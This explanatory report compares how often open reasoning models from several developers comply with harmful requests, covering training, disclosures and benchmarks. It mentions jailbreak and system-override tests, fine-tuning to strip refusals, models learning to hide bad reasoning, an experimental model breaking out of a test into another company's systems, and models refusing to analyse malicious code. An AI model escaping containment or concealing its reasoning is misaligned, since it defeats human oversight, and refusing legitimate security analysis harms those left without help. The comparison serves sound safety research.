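# Comparing the safety of open reasoning models across developers: QwQ, Qwen3, Kimi, Phi-4-reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 against gpt-oss

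## Open reasoning models and the question the comparison has to answer

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which is both, and Alibaba, Microsoft, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have since published their own. These models differ widely in how often they help with harmful requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which went through extensive safety training, refuses such requests far more often than several models whose developers reported little safety work. The difference could come from the training that makes a model reason or from how much safety work each developer chose to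 do, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

People often call these models "open source". Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes that as imprecise shorthand because the developers don't usually release the training data or code. This complicates a safety comparison because outsiders can measure how a model responds to a harmful request, but can rarely rerun the training that led to the response. The models are also widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight.

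### How developers train a reasoning model

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The pretrained model continues text fluently but has had no deliberate training in answering or declining requests. The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers. This step is called distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the answers or the reasoning in them.

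Then comes reasoning reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It rewards the model for answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a detailed account of the method. For each question the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in DeepSeek's case. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, and the algorithm scores the answer against the rest of its group:

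$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and the others less likely. If four of the sixteen answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

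The questions in this step are mathematics, coding and logic problems, so the calculation neither rewards nor penalizes refusing a dangerous request, and any change in the model's refusals is a side effect. DeepSeek did add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which might preserve old habits. But it gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the reference drifted along with the model.

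General and safety training comes last. Safety training aims to make a model decline harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. No simple program can check whether a refusal was right, so DeepSeek trained a separate reward model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

DeepSeek's scores for its intermediate versions show that these steps have different effects. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 59.0% to 74.0%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well responses to general requests match people's preferences, only from 50.1 to 55.8. The final stage, which mixed reasoning problems with general requests, raised AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6. Neither test measures refusal, but the pattern makes it plausible that a model's conduct depends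 heavily on the late, general stage, which a developer is free to keep short.

This order is conventional, but developers sometimes vary it. DeepSeek alternated between the two methods, with a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly 800,000 samples between its two rounds of reinforcement learning (see the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Microsoft used no reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning. The model learned by imitating reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and its training data also included safety-focused examples (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, 2025). Safety work can also begin before either method is applied, as when OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining text for gpt-oss.

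### Why refusals count for more when the weights are public

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen inputs and outputs, close an abuser's account, and change its safeguards when a new problem appears. Someone who downloads the weights may run them with no filter. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that some businesses will have to rebuild for themselves the safeguards that surround its hosted models.

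DeepSeek's position is much the same. It rates R1 as moderately safe by itself and considerably safer with a "risk control system", a layer outside the model. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that the company advised developers who use open models to add similar measures. Not all of them will, so the refusals trained into the weights are the only safeguard that reliably comes with the download.

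Most users never retrain a model, so how often it refuses as shipped matters for them. But both OpenAI and DeepSeek concede that further fine-tuning can remove a public model's refusals. The determined minority who might do this call for a different test, worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. Evaluators train the model further themselves to find out how dangerous it could become. The result then has to be compared with existing models to measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what those models already make possible. For biological risk, OpenAI's comparison models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Qwen3's thinking version and Kimi K2.

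Some safety measures target that minority directly. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. A user who strips the refusals from such a model does not recover the missing knowledge. Refusal rates would not reflect this work, so a developer can do serious safety work and still score poorly on them.

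Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, goes further and tells Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. That is fair, especially for models that run code or handle files. A comparison of bare models measures only one component of that system, but when someone runs the weights at home without a filter, the model is most of the system.

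The basic measure in such a comparison is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests for which a model gives the requested help. When testers disguise or manipulate the requests to get past refusals, this share is called the attack success rate. Usually a second language model, the judge, decides whether each response was harmful or a refusal, so its errors affect the measured rates.

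A model can reach a low rate by refusing everything, so over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, needs its own measurement. Over-refusal can hinder legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that the commercial American models Hugging Face first turned to for its investigation refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and that it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

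### The models

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Long chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion | Yes |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | March 2025 | 32.5 billion | Yes |
| Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Microsoft | April 2025 | 14 billion | Yes |
| Qwen3 (eight sizes) | Alibaba | May 2025 (technical report) | 0.6 to 235 billion | Can be switched off |
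| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 671 billion | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | No |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 20.9 and 116.8 billion | Yes, at three levels of effort |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 1 trillion | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Yes, at maximum effort by default |

Models with similar names can differ in ways that matter later in this report. In the original Qwen3 release, a user can turn off thinking mode, the setting in which the model writes its chain of thought, without changing the weights. Later versions such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 have no switch, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, so a result for "Qwen3" is hard to interpret without knowing which version and mode the testers used. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning after a short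 additional phase of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

Kimi K2 needs the most care because comparisons often list it as a reasoning model, but it wasn't one when first released. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* announcement calls the chat version "a reflex-grade model without long thinking", and Moonshot released the long-thinking version, K2 Thinking, only on 6 November 2025. The original wasn't trained to produce long chains of thought, but The Decoder went too far in writing that it had no special reasoning training, since Moonshot's account of the training includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

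K2 had some of the reinforcement learning without the long chain of thought, and Phi-4-reasoning has the long chain of thought without any reinforcement learning of its own. Such models are useful because if every model had both or neither, we couldn't tell which one affects refusals by comparing them.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a reasoning model complies with many harmful requests. To say that reasoning training caused this, one has to know how the starting model behaved, meaning the model as it was before the training step under study. Write *c*ₛ for the starting model's harmful compliance rate and *c* for the released model's. Then

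$$c = c_s + E - R$$

where *E* is the rise that reasoning training causes and *R* is the reduction that later safety training achieves. Outsiders can usually measure *c* and sometimes *c*ₛ. They can almost never measure *E* and *R* separately, and the three explanations disagree about exactly those.

On the erosion explanation, reasoning reinforcement learning itself makes models less likely to refuse. Thousands of training steps that reward a model for reaching an answer might also make it more inclined to answer harmful requests. *E* is then large wherever developers use the method, and in the strong version *R* never makes up for it. If so, every model trained this way should comply with harmful requests more often than its starting model, and more reinforcement learning should mean more compliance. One heavily trained reasoning model that refuses as reliably as its starting model would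 refute the strong version.

Under the choice explanation, *E* is near zero. A model complies because its developer did little to teach it to refuse, and it would have complied about as often without the reasoning training. Compliance should then fall as the amount and quality of safety work rise, and should be unrelated to the amount of reasoning training. For instance, if Moonshot did the same safety work on K2 and K2 Thinking, the two should comply about equally often.

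The repair explanation combines the two. Under it, reasoning training erodes refusals, and each developer decides whether to restore them. Released models would look much the same under the choice explanation, since in both cases careful developers end up with models that refuse. The practical advice differs, though, because if reasoning training erodes refusals, safety training done beforehand is partly undone, and anyone who downloads a safe model and trains it further on mathematics may weaken its refusals without meaning to. If it doesn't, a developer can do safety training at any point without having to repeat it.

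| Observation | Erosion | Choice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance after reasoning reinforcement learning, before further safety training | Rises | Stays level | Rises |
| Compliance after that safety training | Stays above the starting model's | Depends on the safety training | Depends on the safety training |
| Compliance with more reasoning training and the same safety training | Higher | The same | Higher |

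To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to take a starting model that already refuses, give it reasoning reinforcement learning with no safety examples, and measure harmful compliance before and after. If the rate doesn't rise, the choice explanation stands. If it rises, they would then add safety training and measure again. A return to the old rate would favour repair, while a rate that stays high despite a serious effort would favour erosion. A low rate in gpt-oss would count against strong erosion, but it can't settle the question by itself because it fits both an *E* near zero and a large *E* that OpenAI's safety training cancelled out.

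Some reasoning models don't meet the requirement that the starting model already refuses. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and not on DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that people tend to compare it with. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that reasoning training for a family of small open models also began from the pretrained version, not the preference-tuned one. In such cases, if the reasoning model refuses less than the chat model, reasoning training may not have weakened refusal at all, because the pretrained model had not yet been taught to refuse. Phi-4-reasoning comes closer to meeting the requirement, since Microsoft started from Phi-4, a finished chat model, but its training mix also included safety examples, which makes the effect of reasoning training harder to isolate.

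The experiment also needs controls, because any further training might affect refusals, whatever its subject. That would be a confound, a difference between two models or two tests that could explain a result in place of the supposed cause. One copy of the starting model should get an equal amount of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmless text, and another should learn the same mathematics by distillation. If the distilled copy loses as many refusals as the copy trained with reinforcement learning, and the copy trained on harmless text loses none, the cause is learning to reason at length rather than the reward.

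## Recording what each developer did and disclosed

Researchers can run that experiment on their own small models, but not on QwQ-32B or gpt-oss, because they can't repeat the training of those models. Nearly all the evidence about the released models' safety training comes from the developers' own documents, so a fair comparison starts by recording what those documents contain.

The record should cover the same points for every model, because someone who checks only the models they already suspect will find gaps only in those. Each entry should state what safety examples or safety rewards the developer used and at which stage of training, what it filtered out of the pretraining text, what it tested before release, and which results it published.

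The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is a good template. Each entry gives a question, what Alibaba has disclosed on it, a link, a score of 0 or 1 with the reason, and an example of an answer that would earn the point. A reader who disagrees with a score can check the source. Alibaba earned 3 points on the first 16 questions, which concern data.

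The record uses three marks for safety work because a yes or no would leave out too much detail. "Reported" means that the developer describes the work and gives a figure for its size or result. "Reported without numbers" means that the developer describes the work only in words. "Not reported" means that the developer's main documents for the model do not mention it.

The record also has to cover the earlier model that each model was built on. Alibaba, for instance, built QwQ-32B on Qwen2.5-32B, so any filtering of the pretraining text happened when it made the older model. Someone who reads only the newest document may enter "not reported" for work described elsewhere.

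### Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3

The model card for Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, released in March 2025, has plenty of advice on sampling settings and long inputs but no information on safety. It describes the training in one line, as pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

According to Qwen's release note, reinforcement learning used outcome-based rewards and began from a "cold-start" version of the model, which usually means one that has already been fine-tuned briefly on example reasoning. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source model QwQ-32B matches DeepSeek-R1* describes two phases. In the first, a program checked answers to mathematics problems and a server ran the model's code. In the second, Qwen used general reward models and rule-based checks to improve instruction following, "human alignment" and the model's performance as an agent.

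Alibaba Cloud's announcement likewise lists "alignment with human preferences" among the gains from that second phase. The phase may have taught QwQ some refusals, but neither account mentions harmful requests, and people also prefer answers for other reasons, such as clarity and tone. The record should therefore quote the phrase and leave the safety entry at "not reported".

The omission is more noticeable because Qwen had raised safety before. In the card for QwQ-32B-Preview, the experimental version released in November 2024, Qwen warned that the model "requires enhanced safety measures". In a longer version of the warning, it said the preview had basic safety measures and promised better ones. The card for the finished model doesn't include the warning or explain what changed, so Qwen may have fixed the problem or may just have written a shorter card.

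Qwen3 has a much longer document, but it mentions safety only once, as a label for data. Qwen built a system that annotated over 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text for educational value, field, domain and safety. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the purpose as better "data filtering and combination", but doesn't specify what counted as unsafe or whether Qwen removed any of it. Stanford CRFM quotes the same passage and gives Alibaba no point for its data processing methods because it finds the description insufficiently specific, which seems right.

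After pretraining, the largest Qwen3 models went through four stages:

1. Qwen fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought for mathematics, code, logic and science problems.
2. It applied reasoning reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. For the largest model, 170 training steps raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. It fine-tuned the model on a mix of responses with and without a chain of thought, so that users could switch thinking mode off.
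4. It applied general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

The fourth stage would be the most natural place for a safety step. Qwen sorts the tasks there into instruction following, format following, preference alignment, tool use and specialized scenarios, such as answering from retrieved documents. It describes preference alignment as a matter of helpfulness, engagement and style, but doesn't list harmlessness. Qwen trained one of the reward models on human preference data, which may have included refusals, but the report doesn't describe that data. The published evaluations cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and languages, and don't include a refusal test.

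The six smaller Qwen3 models skipped these stages. Qwen trained them by distillation, first on responses from larger models and then on their own responses, adjusting their word-by-word probabilities to match those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. An entry for "Qwen3" therefore needs to give the size as well as the mode, because the 4-billion-parameter model never had the reasoning reinforcement learning that the 32-billion-parameter model did.

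The later *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a safety score that Qwen's main report lacks. Qwen trained Qwen3-4B using reinforcement learning with a safety reward. When the reward covered only safety, the model reached near-perfect safety by refusing a great deal, though its scores in mathematics, coding and science barely changed. When the reward also penalized excessive refusal, training raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97, with thinking mode on or off. These scores came from WildGuard, a safety classifier built by other researchers, so the result doesn't depend only on the classifier Qwen used in training.

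This is some of the best evidence in the record because the starting model is the same before and after. It counts against the strong erosion explanation, that later safety training can't make up for the effects of reasoning training. But it doesn't distinguish the choice explanation from the repair explanation, because nobody knows how Qwen3-4B would have scored without the distilled reasoning. It also came after the original release, so it doesn't change the entry for what Qwen disclosed at the time.

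### Moonshot's Kimi models and DeepSeek-R1

Moonshot disclosed more about its safety work on K2 than Qwen did about Qwen3. Its technical report for K2 lists safety among the reinforcement learning tasks. People wrote seed prompts on risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, one model turned these into disguised requests, and another judged whether K2's responses passed. Moonshot didn't say how many safety prompts it used. It also published pass rates from automated attacks on K2, next to those for DeepSeek and Qwen models.

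Disclosures for the later models are less clear. Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro opens with a chart of 14 coding, science and knowledge-work evaluations, none of which measures refusal. The post also describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. This is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's statement that it removed cyber-related data from the training text. Moonshot had released K3 months earlier, so unless it had already filtered K3's pretraining text, K3.1 Pro would start with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The record should quote the statement and note that its scope is unclear.

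DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts. In R1's last reinforcement learning stage, it rewarded harmlessness in the chain of thought as well as in the answer. It did not publish R1's safety test scores until months after the January 2025 release, in an expanded version of its paper.

### Whether Phi-4-reasoning was lightly trained

Phi-4-reasoning is a small model that learned by imitation, but its fine-tuning data show that its developers did more than minimal safety work.

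Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft collected a varied set of safety prompts and added detailed safety guidelines to them. The guidelines' topics included security and ethics, sensitive subjects, respectful conduct and the limits of the model's knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini, which also wrote the mathematics and coding examples, wrote the responses. The team then deleted the guidelines from the prompts before training, so that Phi would have to learn the behaviour without seeing the rules. The trained model still tends to repeat versions of the guidelines in its chain of thought.

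The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes earlier safety work on the starting model. Microsoft trained it for safety using public preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness and datasets the company generated itself, then had testers attack it. On Microsoft's internal jailbreak test, where lower is better, Phi-4 scored 0.073, against 0.114 for Google's Gemma 7B and 0.130 for Meta's Llama-3 8B.

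Microsoft tried two starting points for Phi-4-reasoning, the finished Phi-4 and an earlier version from before the chat and safety training. Both led to about the same reasoning ability, but starting from the finished model gave slightly better safety results, so Microsoft chose it. This small experiment suggests that some refusals survive fine-tuning on long reasoning. The evidence is weak, though, because Microsoft doesn't disclose the size of the difference beyond "slightly".

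The missing part is the amount. Microsoft used more than 1.4 million training examples, and it doesn't give the share that dealt with safety.

The test results are also thin. In Microsoft's main safety test, one language model played a user and tried to draw out harmful content, a jailbreak or protected text, and another judged the responses. Abdin and colleagues summarize the outcome as a "minor regression" from Phi-4 and give no figures. They do give figures for Toxigen, a collection of toxic and neutral statements about groups of people:

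| Toxigen accuracy | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements | 72.6% | 86.7% | 77.3% |
| Neutral statements | 90.0% | 84.7% | 90.5% |

Toxigen tests whether a model can recognize toxic text. A model that does this well may still write such text on request, so the Toxigen numbers don't belong in the refusal column. The Toxigen table is the safety table that a reader skimming the report will find, but it is the least relevant one for this comparison.

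Microsoft used safety examples in two successive models and picked the starting model partly for safety, so "lightly trained" is a poor description of Phi-4-reasoning. If outside tests find that it complies with many harmful requests, then either there was too little safety data, it was the wrong kind, or the long reasoning examples outweighed it. The published record doesn't show which.

Microsoft disclosed more about a successor that also accepts images. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) names four open safety datasets, including WildGuard's. It reports results of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for image prompts on an automated content safety test, presumably the shares of responses that broke the policy. These figures describe a different model, so they can't replace the information missing for Phi-4-reasoning.

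### What OpenAI did for gpt-oss

OpenAI began its safety work on gpt-oss by filtering hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content out of the pretraining text, with particular attention to biology. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier chat model, but doesn't disclose how much text they removed. The model still had some knowledge of biology, since OpenAI found "notable strength" in its answers to biological questions after worst-case fine-tuning.

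OpenAI then trained gpt-oss to reason with reinforcement learning similar to what it used for o3, one of its commercial reasoning models. gpt-oss therefore refuses the most in this comparison despite having had plenty of the training that, according to the erosion explanation, weakens safety.

To teach refusals, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method in which the model learns the text of the safety rules and learns to reason about them before it answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues developed it for OpenAI's commercial reasoning models. It works like this:

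1. OpenAI starts from a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without safety examples.
2. It gives this model a safety-related request together with the text of the relevant rules. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
3. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers that remain. The model now has to recall the rules from memory.
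5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the rules rewards answers that follow them.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. A model trained only on refusals has learned to associate requests like this one with refusal. Deliberative alignment is meant to make the model recall the rule on unauthorized access and refuse because the account isn't the user's. The same rule should lead it to help a user who has lost the password to their own account. However, the subtitle of *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) mentions attributing unsafe behaviour to the base model, which suggests that the method doesn't fully overwrite what a model learned before.

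Microsoft's recipe for Phi-4-reasoning resembles steps 2 and 4, except that o3-mini, not the model being trained, wrote the examples. Microsoft had no equivalent of step 5. If gpt-oss refuses much more reliably than Phi-4-reasoning, step 5 could be the reason, but so could differences in the amount of data or the size of the model.

The OpenAI model card names deliberative alignment but doesn't describe how OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, how many examples it used, or which rules those examples covered. If OpenAI followed the usual steps, it had a version of gpt-oss with reasoning training but no safety training, and the card doesn't report that version's harmful compliance rate. That rate would be *c*ₛ + *E* in the equation from the first section, and subtracting the released model's rate from it would give *R*, the effect of the safety training.

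OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to follow the system message first, then the developer message, then the user when their instructions conflict, using examples it had collected of such conflicts. The system message sets the overall rules for a conversation, and the developer message carries the instructions of whoever built the application. This order matters for an open-weight model because a business that runs gpt-oss may rely on a system message for some of its safeguards.

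OpenAI also chose to put no "direct optimization pressure" on the chain of thought. Its earlier research had found that a model penalized for bad thoughts during training can learn to hide them and still misbehave. Without that pressure, the chain of thought should remain more useful for monitoring the model. OpenAI presumably means only that no reward or penalty depended on what the chain contained, since step 4 of deliberative alignment does train a model to reproduce chains of thought.

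The chain of thought in gpt-oss may contain language that breaks OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered. DeepSeek, by contrast, rewarded harmlessness in R1's chain of thought as well as in its final answer. A tester who judges the whole output may therefore score gpt-oss lower, relative to R1, than a tester who judges only the final answer.

OpenAI compared the two gpt-oss models with o4-mini, a small commercial reasoning model. On its older set of disallowed requests, all three avoided unsafe output at least 94% of the time in every category, scores too high to show much difference between them. OpenAI therefore added a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, made of longer conversations that resemble real use. It also inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and tested whether users could override a system message. In the table, 1 is a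 perfect score.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks, average of 11 categories | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| – threats and harassment | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.695 |
| – non-violent illicit advice | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| – violent illicit advice | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 |
| Jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Jailbreaks, sexual content | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
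| Keeping the system message secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system message | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |

The averages are simple means of OpenAI's category scores. On the Production Benchmarks, the larger gpt-oss model scored higher than o4-mini in nine categories, tied in one and scored lower in violent illicit advice. The smaller model scored clearly lower than o4-mini in that category and lower by half a point or less in three others. Known jailbreaks rarely worked on any of the three models.

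Ranking instructions is the weak spot of both gpt-oss models. They did worse than o4-mini on most of these tests, sometimes by a wide margin, and OpenAI says it doesn't know why. A business that adds a system message to block some kind of misuse can therefore rely on it less with gpt-oss than with o4-mini. OpenAI points out that developers can fine-tune the model to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, but they have to do that work themselves.

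The score is the share of outputs that a judge model did not find unsafe under OpenAI's policies, and the card includes no test of over-refusal. A score of 0.692 means that about 31% of responses on non-violent illicit advice were judged unsafe, but OpenAI made these conversations difficult on purpose, so the figure doesn't estimate how gpt-oss behaves in ordinary use. The main limitation is that OpenAI's refusal tests cover only its own models. The card shows that gpt-oss refuses about as well as o4-mini, but evidence that it refuses more than Qwen3 or Kimi K2 has to come from tests by other people.

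### What an empty entry means

"Not reported" doesn't mean the developer did nothing. According to OpenAI's model card, OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past refusals when it asked Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 about biological weapons. So Qwen3 evidently refused some dangerous requests, even though Qwen had described no safety training for it. It might have learned this from preference data, the pretraining text, or a safety step that Qwen left out of the report.

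This affects how to test the choice explanation, which predicts that compliance falls as safety work increases. A researcher who enters zero for every "not reported" and compares the result with refusal rates is measuring whether developers who publish more have models that refuse more. That may be true for other reasons, since a company that expects outside scrutiny might both train more carefully and write longer reports. It is safer to treat "not reported" as missing data, ask the developer, and check whether the conclusion still holds if that developer did a moderate amount of safety training.

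A long description of safety training can also mislead, because it shows only that the developer tried to make the model safe. Microsoft's model got slightly worse on safety even though its training included safety examples. OpenAI describes its methods in by far the most detail, but it discloses less than DeepSeek about how much safety data it used.

The table covers the original release of each model and is based on the developers' own documents. "Safety training" means training examples or rewards that the developer says are about safety, and "safety tests" means tests of whether the model gives harmful responses.

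| Model | Safety training | Safety tests | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Not reported | Not reported | Qwen warned about the safety of the preview version only |
| Qwen3 | Not reported | Not reported | Safety labels on pretraining text, with no account of what Qwen removed |
| Kimi K2 | Reported without numbers | Reported | Safety prompts formed part of the reinforcement learning |
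| Phi-4-reasoning | Reported without numbers | Reported without numbers | Starting model had its own safety training and published test scores |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reported | Reported | DeepSeek published the test scores months after release |
| gpt-oss | Reported without numbers | Reported | Pretraining filter reported without numbers; no test of over-refusal |

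## Measuring compliance with harmful requests

Outside tests that compare gpt-oss with other developers' models mostly follow the same procedure. The testers send the same set of harmful requests to every model under the same settings. A judge model scores the responses, and the testers report each model's harmful compliance rate, ideally with a confidence interval. The testers make choices at each step, and some of these change the rate by more than the difference between two developers' models.

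### Choosing the requests

Most studies use the same few published sets of harmful requests. The set sizes below come from *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (2026), whose test models include QwQ-32B and R1-0528, and from *Self-ReSET* (2026).

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Prompts meant to draw out unsafe responses |
| HarmBench | 400 in text, with a standard subset of 200 | Seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violations |
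| StrongREJECT | 313 | Requests for specific harmful information, with a rubric for scoring the answers |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Short descriptions of harmful behaviour |

Some evaluators combine several sets. For instance, the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with one the company built itself.

These sets have been public for a long time, so a developer may have trained on them, on purpose or by accident. A model could then refuse the benchmark's requests and still comply with similar ones. To reduce this risk, the FlagEval team at BAAI, a Beijing research institute, created 120 new requests for its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). The team showed language models examples from six of HarmBench's categories and had them write more. People then checked and edited these, keeping 20 per category. The team also made 96 jailbreak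 prompts from new variants of known tactics. The report labels the results "StrongREJECT", but it uses only that benchmark's scoring rubric, not its prompts.

Compliance rates depend on the severity of the requests as well as their subject. A set of mostly mild requests will tend to produce more compliance than one about nerve agents, so two rates are comparable only if the requests are similar in both respects. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) balances 1,128 harmful requests across six subjects and three levels of risk.

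### Running the models and scoring the responses

Testing models under "the same settings" can mean giving every model identical settings or running each one as its developer recommends, which is closer to what most users do. *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* used identical settings, running each model at a temperature of 0.6 (a measure of how random its choice of words is) and letting it write up to about 32,800 tokens. Either approach is reasonable if the testers say which they chose, along with the thinking mode or level of effort.

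The easiest way to score a response is to search it for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this can badly overstate harm. It counts a response as compliance even if the model refuses in other words or discusses the subject without giving any useful help. Gao and colleagues found no explicit refusal in 85% of the full-size R1's responses using this method. When they had a judge model rate how harmful each final answer was, R1 averaged only about 23% of the maximum score.

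StrongREJECT's rubric deals with this by scoring how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. An answer that sounds convincing (0.8) but has little specific content (0.2) scores 0.5.

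For reasoning models, measured compliance also depends on whether the chain of thought is scored. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the final answer is unsafe. On the same SORRY-Bench requests, the paper's judge found unsafe content in 13.3% of Qwen3-32B's final answers, but in 21.9% of its responses when the chain of thought was included.

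Whatever the rule, testers should compare some of the judge's decisions with human ones. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for a vote among judge models from different developers. People agreed with 88% of the vote's "compliant" labels, and the vote caught 92% of the responses that people had labelled compliant. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model with a 30% compliance rate from one with 2%, but probably not 3% from 2%.

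### The FlagEval results and what chance could explain

The FlagEval team tested four models relevant to this comparison. The table gives the number of requests each model complied with, calculated from the reported rates. This conversion seems safe because the rates in each category are all multiples of 5%, as they would be if each of 20 requests received one yes-or-no verdict.

| Requests | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | gpt-oss-120b, high effort |
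|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs (20) | 8 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Misinformation (20) | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Cybercrime (20) | 15 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Harassment (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Illegal activity (20) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General harm (20) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **All harmful requests (120)** | **36 (30.0%)** | **36 (30.0%)** | **9 (7.5%)** | **2 (1.7%)** |
| 95% interval | 22.5–38.7% | 22.5–38.7% | 4.0–13.6% | 0.5–5.9% |
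| **Jailbreaks (96)** | **38 (39.6%)** | **61 (63.5%)** | **2 (2.1%)** | **0 (0.0%)** |
| 95% interval | 30.4–49.6% | 53.6–72.5% | 0.6–7.3% | 0–3.8% |

The intervals are not in the team's report, but anyone can work them out from the counts. If someone wrote another 120 requests of the same kind, R1 probably wouldn't comply with exactly 36 of them. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed one reasonably well:

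$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

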